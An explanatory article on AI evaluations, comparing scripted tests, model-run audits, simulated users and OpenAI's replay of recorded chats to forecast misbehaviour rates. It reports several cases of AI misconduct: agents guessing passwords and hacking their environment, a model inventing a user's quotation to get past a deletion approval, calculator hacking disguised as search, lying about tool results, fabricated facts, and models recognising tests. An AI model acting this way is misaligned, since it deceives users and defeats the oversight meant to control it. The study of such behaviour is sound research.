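# Combining scripted scenarios with recorded real use in AI evaluations

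## What do scripted tests and recorded use each tell an evaluator?

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out how an AI system behaves, usually before its developer releases it. Most current evaluations concern large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as agents that write code or browse the web with little supervision. Evaluators want to know, among other things, whether a model will lie to its users, work around a restriction or help someone commit a crime. To find out, they can use scripted tests and records of real use.

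A scripted scenario is a test situation that a person or a model writes to provoke or reveal a particular behaviour. An evaluator might tell a model that it manages a hospital's records, plant a memo about fraud among the files and watch what happens. A recorded trace contains the user's messages, the model's outputs and its tool calls (commands it uses to run a program or a search) from one session of real use. Developers hold many such traces but mostly cannot share them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a public exception called WildChat, which contains one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats.

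Both scripted tests and recorded use need a grader to decide whether each output counts as the behaviour in question. The grader is a person or, at any large scale, another model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Thinking to grade conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. An evaluator can run a grader over a fair sample of real use to measure a behaviour's prevalence, which is the share of turns or sessions that show it, often stated per 100,000 turns. After the release of GPT-5.4, for example, the prevalence of "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool and passes this off as a search, was 35.2 per 100,000. Such a figure counts the cases the grader flags, so a grader that misses half the cases will halve the measured prevalence.

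The transfer gap is the difference between how often a behaviour occurs in a test and how often it occurs in real use. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, which means a model's ability to tell a test from real use, or its belief, stated or unstated, that it is in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than with a real user.

### Can it, will it, and how often?

Evaluators ask three questions about a bad behaviour: whether the model can do it, whether it will do it in a given situation, and how often it will do so in real use. They can easily mistake evidence about one of these for an answer to another.

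The *can* question concerns capability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separates capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviours it may show while completing them. Scripted tests suit capability because ordinary users seldom ask for the hardest thing a model can do. Logs of recipe and homework requests provide little evidence of whether a model could rescue a failed virology experiment. So OpenAI put 350 virology questions to its GPT-5.6 models, according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), and ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find the most they could do. It ran the safety tests at the lowest effort setting, since that is how most people use the product. A model that fails a capability test might still succeed with better prompting or a longer run, so OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound.

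Whether a model *will* do something is always a question about some situation. Here too the scripted scenario does well, because the evaluator can build the situation and run it as many times as the budget allows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from the developer of Claude, contains a stark case. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that sat behind a login screen, without giving them a password. Every model tried to guess its way in, in every run. In about a fifth of runs Mythos 5.1 went on to more drastic hacks of its environment. That is about as firm an answer to the *will* question as anyone could want. It contains no information at all about how often a user leaves an agent stranded at a login screen. (Recorded traces can answer the *will* question as well, if the situation is common: one pulls out every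 session with a login screen and counts. For rare situations there may be nothing to pull out.)

How often a behavior occurs depends as much on what users bring to the model as on the model itself, and only recorded use, or a sample that stands in for it, shows what users bring. Anthropic's records of Mythos 5.1's training show how much the mix of situations can change a rate. A classifier looked for episodes in which the model used or searched for credentials it should not have. With the same model, the classifier flagged no episodes on a fixed set of older training environments, but 0.43% of episodes across the full training mix, which included newer environments. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticizes single propensity scores more generally for being sensitive to the mix of situations in the benchmark.

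### Thirty failures in a hundred

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 versions of some awkward situation and the model misbehaves in 30 of them. It is tempting to say that the model misbehaves 30% of the time. But the evaluator chose to present the situation 100 times out of 100, and users will not. The failures that this situation contributes in real use are a product of two numbers:

failures per session = (share of sessions in which the situation arises) × (share of those in which the model misbehaves)

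The test estimates only the second number. If the situation arises once in 100,000 sessions, and the model acts there as it did in the test, the product is 0.3 failures per 100,000 sessions. If it arises once in 1,000, the product is 30 per 100,000, even though the test result is the same. On a service with ten million sessions a day, those rates mean 30 and 3,000 failures a day. Neither is obviously negligible, and a developer would probably respond to them differently.

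This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the model acts the same way in use as in the test. The 30% may be too high if the evaluator wrote more tempting versions of the situation than users produce. It may be too low if the model detected the test and misbehaved less than it would in use. The product also covers only one situation. To estimate total prevalence, the evaluator would have to repeat the calculation for every situation in which the model might misbehave, including those that nobody thought to write down.

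Recorded use has the opposite weakness. If 10,000 ordinary sessions contain no failures, that is decent evidence against common failures, since one that occurs once in 1,000 sessions should have turned up about ten times. It is very poor evidence about the awkward situation. If that situation occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including it and about a 3% chance of including a failure. A model that fails in 30% of such situations would therefore pass this check about 97% of the time. More data helps only slowly. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million, and estimating such rates takes special sampling methods.

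### From contrived to natural

Evaluators can also use tests that fall between these two extremes. The usual forms range from wholly invented to wholly real, and with a more realistic test, an evaluator has less control over the situation but gets a better idea of how often it occurs.

Hand-written prompts are the most contrived kind of test. They take little work to write, every model can receive exactly the same ones, and they can describe situations that have never occurred. They can also be narrow, and models may recognise them as tests. Evaluators can ground them in real work. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), a project of the US standards institute NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, started from uses of AI that experts in financial services described, such as filing reports of suspicious activity. Language models then expanded these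 into 107 detailed scenarios, with people reviewing each stage. The experts filled in a worksheet on the use case, sector, users, intended outcomes, expected impacts and metrics. The worksheet did not cover how often each use arises, so the scenarios are more realistic but are not weighted by frequency.

A single prompt cannot show how a model behaves on the tenth turn of a conversation, so evaluators use audits in which one model tests another. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessments of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

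An audit in Petri begins with a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of the situation to explore. The running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* is a seed that calls for a user at the start of a manic episode who wants support for destructive plans. From this seed, a model called the auditor invents the details. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message), declares any tools the story needs and writes an opening message, perhaps about a plan to empty a savings account tonight and drive to Nevada. The target, the model under test, receives only these and replies. The auditor then writes the next message and made-up results for any tools the target has called, and the cycle repeats for up to 30 turns by default. If the target pushes back, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a softer approach,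 such as asking for help with a spontaneous road trip. The target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch. At the end, a third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy, citing the messages that support each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 dimensions.

An automated auditor can test more broadly and adapt its pressure to the target, but its scores are even less like frequencies. For example, it may find a failure only after rewinding the conversation twice. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) warns that overall scores are "rarely useful in absolute terms", because many seeds do not try to elicit the behaviour that a given score measures. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds that the share of seeds that could elicit it is "largely arbitrary". Anthropic considers comparisons between models on the same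 seeds generally informative. That seems right as a rule, but comparisons can also mislead. In OpenAI's tests with simulated adversarial users, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in conversations about self-harm. Online experiments, however, showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI was still investigating the discrepancy when it released the model.

Evaluators can avoid inventing a user by selecting difficult cases from real traffic. The wording, typos and odd context are then authentic, but the sample is skewed towards difficult cases. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. One of its test sets for factual errors consists of conversations that users had flagged for such errors. A score on such a set measures progress on old failures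 and may miss new kinds that only the new model has. Old failures are still worth testing. In its account of safeguards for long-running agents, OpenAI reports that improvement on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production.

With replayed traffic, the evaluator doesn't choose the scenarios. The evaluator draws recorded conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next turn. The recorded part that is kept is called the prefix. When the model is unreleased and the aim is to forecast its behaviour in use, the procedure is called deployment simulation. Because the prefixes are a fair sample of recent use, the share of bad responses estimates how common they are, and the evaluator can find failures nobody anticipated. However, the evaluator can't produce rare situations on demand. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior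 before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate the method can measure at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages and reserves scripted tests for severe cases that are rarer than that. The people in the prefixes were also talking to an older model, and they never reply to the new one.

Live monitoring, the least scripted method, covers the new model with its own users. For the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all external use that involves tools. Anthropic monitored internal use of Fable 5.1 and found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one instance, which no scenario author had to think of, a deletion required the user's explicit approval and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written.

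These are real events, but their rate still needs careful interpretation. Anthropic's monitoring included evaluation transcripts as well as organic traffic, so the denominator is not all real use. Fable 5.1 seemed somewhat more prone than Mythos 5 to distort users' intentions when instructing other agents, but Anthropic could not tell whether the model itself had changed or only the safeguards and instructions around it. A scripted test could have held the safeguards and instructions fixed. Monitoring also detects failures only after they happen. A developer can get some of this evidence before public release by monitoring its own staff's use of the model, though their work presumably differs quite a bit from the public's.

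## Why does behaviour in a test differ from behaviour in use?

An evaluator can run a test correctly, on the same model that users will get, and still get the wrong rate for a behaviour. Five things may differ between the test and real use: the inputs the model receives, the environment it works in, how users respond to it, the mistakes the grader makes, and any signs that the model is being tested. Each difference can make the test's rate too high or too low.

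### Inputs and environment

Choong and colleagues suspect that unrealistic scenarios are part of why AI systems do worse in real use than in the laboratory. Scenarios are often unrepresentative on purpose. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, acceptance of shutdown and similar matters. Human raters gave a sample of the scenarios 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility, but the set includes jailbreaks (prompts that try to defeat a model's safeguards) and other attacks meant to stress the models. GPT-5.2 failed about 13% of the scenarios, but this figure can't be used to estimate its failure rate in ordinary conversations.

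Real inputs can be unrepresentative too, if they are old. Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour rates by replaying recent ChatGPT traffic, and then did the same with the older conversations in WildChat. The forecasts from recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat by a factor of 2.44. (Age may not be the whole reason, since people who came to WildChat for free access may differ from ChatGPT's usual customers.)

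People using a model word the same problem differently from a benchmark. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested models directly on questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, and also gave the questions to paid participants, who had to find the answers by chatting with a model. Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, with the user typing in the question nearly word for word and submitting the model's answer. In over 300 conversations, a participant got a question wrong that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times it was asked directly. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Users had often asked a related question instead or left out information the model needed.

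Small details in a patient's message can also change the advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which some patients' messages mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases this shifted the advice, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The wide interval leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but a test that lists only symptoms would not detect it.

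The environment is everything around the conversation: the system prompt, the tools, the files and any failures in them. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was about 21 times that. Most of the error apparently came from differences between the replay environment and the real one. Tests can easily leave out failures, since a mock tool may work every time while real services time out and lose their connections. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour.

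### People using the model

The best evidence on users comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is a randomised study of whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant medical conditions.

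The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, asked each to play the patient in up to two scenarios, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups got a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. For comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the three models and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

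| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. They did worse at naming a condition, with the control group's odds of success 1.76 times as high as theirs.

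All three rows use the same ten scenarios, so the mix of situations cannot explain the drop. Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information; in 7 of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Wording also mattered. Two users described almost the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told the user who said the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

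Some of the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had more chances to match. Comparing the recommended course of action is fairer, because each answer had to be a single option, and that score fell by about 12 points. The participants were also paid £2.25 to play patients, without a real patient's fear or pain, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

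Behaviour also depends on who the users are. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model found the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students presumably know which details to mention and which suggestions to take seriously.

The row on simulated patients is perhaps the most worrying for an evaluator, because simulated users are the usual substitute for real ones. GPT-4o, which played the patients, was told that it had no medical knowledge and must not invent symptoms, but it still did better than people, and its results were far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios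 people would find hard. A scenario on which they scored 10 points higher for the course of action was only 2 to 3 points easier for people, and for naming a condition there was no relationship between the two scores.

### Simulated users in agent tests

Bean and colleagues tried one simulator with one prompt. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 simulators on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the right state. Zhou and colleagues also had 451 people play the customer on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

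The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. The simulated customers often gave a name, an email address and an order number in the first message, while a real customer might say only that they needed help with a return.

Results also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They also tested the agent with real people and found that the simulator represented some of them better than others. Its average error was 11.7 points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of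 African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group.

In both of these studies people were following instructions, so none of them could decide not to buy. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used sales conversations between an AI agent and actual customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, some of whom went on to pay. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to some point, asked for the customer's next message, and had another model classify both the real message and the simulated one. For customers who eventually paid, the results for real and simulated messages were nearly the same. Customers who did not pay showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages but in only 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers asked about the price at points where real customers said they were busy and went quiet.

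Simulated users can be too argumentative as well as too agreeable. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements. Luna, a GPT-6 model, pushed back after 27.1% of both when it played the user. It mostly objected when the assistant's position was wrong, even if the user it was playing had taken the same position. When the assistant agreed with one real user's argument that nothing ever falls into a black hole, the user repeated the argument, whereas Luna, in the same role, explained why it fails.

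That would spoil a test of sycophancy, which is meant to show whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Luna would apply pressure mainly when the answer was wrong and the model should give way. Two Claude models responded to a challenge much more like real users, though they pushed back far more often overall. Huang therefore recommends that evaluators check each simulator separately.

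Better prompts have not reliably fixed these problems. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Training on real conversations looks more promising. When Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on their transcripts, the correlation between simulated and real accuracy on new questions rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues found that assistants appeared to perform substantially worse when tested with simulators trained on real conversations. But a lower score is not always more realistic. Four specialised simulators in Zhou and colleagues' comparison produced success rates below the human figure, apparently because they followed their role instructions poorly.

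### Graders and signs of a test

Grading errors can distort the comparison between tests and real use, because real messages look different from scripted ones. Huang's grader missed some cases in which a real user had curtly sent the same request again after a challenge. Chen warns of the opposite mistake, in which a grader takes a curt message for resistance. If a grader catches 90% of cases in test transcripts and 45% in real ones, a behaviour will look twice as common in the test even if the true rates are equal. If it misses the same share of cases in both, the ratio between the two rates stays the same.

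Developers usually check their graders against human raters, but a grader that agrees with people on scripted scenarios may not agree with them on recorded use, or vice versa. Petrova and Burden compared their grader with human raters on 50 scripted scenarios. The overall scores correlated well (0.84), but agreement on which specific failures had occurred was very poor (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect). This is a reason to doubt that the overall scores would still match human ratings on less tidy data.

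A fixed scoring rule can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues report that, of the conversations with real people that τ-bench's program marked as failures, the people judged 70.6% successful. The people also judged 33% of the program's passes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of these disagreements may be the people's mistakes, since a customer may leave satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong booking.

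The model may also react to the test itself. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. This shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise tests, but not whether recognising one changes how a model behaves.

### Errors that cancel

These errors can cancel out, so a test can give the right rate by accident. Suppose a coding agent deletes files without permission in 20 of every 100,000 real sessions. The tasks in the test are messier than ordinary work, which makes deletions four times as common, but the tools in the test never fail, which cuts deletions to a quarter. The test therefore gives the correct rate of 20 per 100,000. If an engineer then makes the tools realistic, the test rate will rise to 80, and the improvement will look like a mistake. If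 users start to bring tasks as messy as those in the test, the real rate will rise to 80 while the test still gives 20.

Williams and colleagues note that input and environment errors in their forecasts can partly cancel in this way. User effects can cancel too. In Chang and colleagues' study, the small model Llama-3.1-8b did about as well on mathematics with users as without them. Yet across all subjects, its accuracy with users was lower on 39% of questions and higher on 44%. Users left out information, which lowered accuracy, but they also caught some of Llama's many mistakes. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes, and its accuracy with users was lower on 57% of questions and higher on only 15%.

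Seshadri and colleagues' results contain a similar case. They picked 18 shop tasks, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, on which the agent had succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time with simulated customers. That makes the simulated average 50%, and the average with people in the United States was 45.2%, which looks like a decent match. But on the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it managed only 39.0%. The average error at each level was 15.1 points, about three times the error in the total. (Some of this is probably noise. Each level had only three tasks, and a task that went into the bottom level because the agent failed it five times out of five can only improve on a second measurement.)

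Treating a hard test as a worst case is therefore risky. Petrova and Burden's scenarios very likely overstate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, but the forecast for calculator hacking was far too low, and Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions within one small set of tasks. A correct average is not much reassurance either. When Chen told the simulator that it was allowed to lose interest, its average error fell to about a fifth, but mostly because it had become too cold in conversations where the customer went on to buy. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a simulator should also reproduce which kinds of interactions fail, and how.

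## How are recorded conversations replayed to forecast a new model's behaviour?

In deployment simulation, an unreleased model continues recorded conversations. This mostly avoids the difficulty of making simulated users behave like real ones, because real users wrote the messages. The developer can also check the resulting forecasts after the model's release.

Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described an early version of the method in a December 2025 OpenAI blog post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported a pilot meant mainly to catch large increases in bad behaviour before release. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues tested the method much more fully by comparing forecasts for three releases with the rates they measured afterwards.

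### From a prefix to a forecast

The procedure has five steps. First, the developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each one's prefix, meaning the conversation up to and including that message. For example, if a user sent GPT-5.2 six messages while planning a holiday and the third is picked, the prefix is the user's first three messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies.

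Next, the new model reads the prefix and answers the last message, in an environment as close to the real product as the developer can make it. Williams and colleagues write X → Y when model X answers prefixes from conversations with model Y. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 takes over conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. (The arrow points from the new model to the old one, which takes some getting used to.) If r(5.4 → 5.2) is the share of these replies that show some behaviour, and r(5.4) is the share in real use after the release, the forecast is simply

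r(5.4) ≈ r(5.4 → 5.2)

In the third step, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective test showed that the audit would have caught it before that model's release. One success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the audit would catch something rarer or better hidden.

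The developer then adds any new behaviours to its list, freezes the grader's instructions and records the forecasts. After the release, it runs the same grader on real traffic from the new model and compares the observed rates with the forecasts. Keeping the grader fixed prevents a change in the grader from being mistaken for a change in the model. It also means the comparison can't reveal the grader's mistakes if they are equally common before and after the release.

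### The GPT-5.4 test

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and the rest were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. All the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, conversations by OpenAI staff, any use through ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex or outside software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. Because these exclusions apply to both the forecasts and the outcomes, the study can't show how well the method works for, say, someone who uploads a contract and asks for a summary.

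The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

A useful simulation should forecast better than simpler methods, so the team compared it with two. The first uses the previous model's rate of misbehaviour as the forecast for the new one. The second uses OpenAI's difficult prompts, which are real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. The team converted scores on these prompts into rates with a formula fitted to past releases. The second comparison covers only nine of the content categories, because OpenAI has no difficult prompts for the others.

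The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered its forecasts in early March 2026, before the release, together with the statistical tests it would run. After the release it made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April it registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so nobody could have adjusted the new forecasts to fit them. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

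The revision did not improve the forecast in every category. In the March system card, the forecast share of replies complying with the harassment policy was 99.9534%, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The April forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, and the actual rate in use was 63.4.

### Which way, and how much?

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with the difficult prompts in 27 cases, one for each of nine categories in each of three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in 7.

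Over all 27 cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 20 correct directions against 16 for the difficult prompts. On the 14 smaller changes, the difficult prompts did slightly better, with 9 right against 8. This is only weak evidence against the simulation, since many small changes are probably noise. But the result for GPT-5.4, the only release with blinded forecasts, is less impressive than the headline figure, because each method got 7 of the 9 directions right.

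Three of the difficult prompts' six misses on large changes came from the prompts about extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to these prompts, so they showed no change at any of the three releases, and the team counted each tie as a miss. A test set that never draws an unsafe answer is of little use for forecasting, but a larger set might have done better.

The size of the rates is harder to forecast. Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because the rates range from about 1 to over 300 per 100,000, and any forecast that puts the common behaviours high and the rare ones low will correlate well with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Correlation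 also doesn't detect a constant bias, since forecasts that were all three times too low would correlate perfectly.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×, so if a behaviour's real rate is 10 per 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much worse, as a selection from the GPT-5.4 results shows. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
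|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The best evidence for the method is probably the row on lying about tools, which covers misstated and invented tool results. This behaviour became three times as common with GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly, while a forecast that assumes no change cannot predict any increase.

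The GPT-5.4 forecast was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in nine of the 20 categories. It was too low in all nine, which should worry a developer.

### Scoring the forecasts

An error factor does not take into account how many cases a rate is based on. For the formal tests, Williams and colleagues therefore used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. With K bad replies among N, and a forecast rate of p, it is

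loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

A lower loss is better. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 real replies are bad. A forecast of 20 per 100,000 then has a loss of 190.3, a forecast of 10 has a loss of 194.2, and a forecast of 40 has a loss of 196.5. Forecasting half the actual rate therefore raises the loss by about 4 points, and forecasting double the rate raises it by about 6. If 200 replies were bad instead of 20, the same errors would raise the loss by about 39 and 62 points.

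The team divided each loss by N and averaged over the categories, so common behaviours dominate the result. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, which raised the simulation's average loss more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did.

The team used a sign-flip test to judge whether a difference in average loss could be due to chance. They took the difference between the two methods in each of the nine categories, reversed the signs in all 512 possible combinations, and counted how many combinations gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average. In the final comparison with the difficult prompts, 24 combinations did, giving p = 0.047.

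That final figure reflects corrections to two errors the team found after seeing the outcomes. One was a programming error in the difficult-prompt forecasts, and the other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts (74 instead of 267.7). Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation had the lower loss, with the p-value for the average.

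| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Williams and colleagues say that the 0.047 figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release did not convincingly beat either rival.

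No version of the comparison with GPT-5.2's rates supported the simulation. On the corrected figures, the simulation's average loss was slightly higher than that of GPT-5.2's rates. But this result depends on a few common behaviours. The average would have favoured the simulation if fabricated facts had been excluded, and excluding lying about tools would have made the simulation look much worse.

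Williams and colleagues partly explain the result by pointing out that many rates hardly changed between the two models. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This explanation is reasonable, but the 8 of 11 figure makes the method look better than it is. Selecting the categories that changed guarantees that a forecast of no change will be wrong by at least 1.5× in every one of them, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

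### Calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, which it forecast would become much rarer with GPT-5.4 but which became about three times as common. Sampling chance can't explain this. The team had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay, and a sample of that size would contain about three cases at the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, compared with about 70 at the real rate.

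Two things could have gone wrong. Users may have brought different conversations to GPT-5.4 than to GPT-5.2, or GPT-5.4 may have behaved differently in the replay than in the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own conversations. There the prefixes are right by construction, so any remaining difference from real use comes from the environment (or from chance). The difference between 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4, on the other hand, comes from the prefixes, because the model and the environment are the same in both. The two parts multiply to give the full error:

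r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 turns in real use, 10 times in 5.4 → 5.4 and 20 times in 5.4 → 5.2. The environment cuts the rate to a quarter and the old prefixes double it, so the forecast is half the real rate.

In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The full error for calculator hacking was 21×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

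Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies with a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also requires a browser tool, and a replay has to imitate tools whose results depend on the outside world, which is a harder problem.

If they are right, this is good news, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The developer can also run part of the check before a release, by replaying the old model on prefixes from its own conversations and comparing the results with its real traffic. This would catch a general fault in the environment, but it might miss one that matters only when the new model does something the old one did not.

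### Old conversations and new traffic

Williams and colleagues call the method a single-turn approximation because each replay stops after one reply. This harms estimates of a per-turn rate less than one might expect. Every reply in real use also follows some prefix (the conversation up to that point), so with the right prefixes, one reply to each would be enough to estimate the rate.

The prefixes can distort the forecast because they contain the old model's earlier replies and the users' reactions to them. If the new model encourages a lonely user to depend on it from the first message, by the tenth message their conversation may not resemble any in the old model's records. However, the comparison between 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4 includes this effect, and for these two models the prefixes never caused an error of more than about 2.5×.

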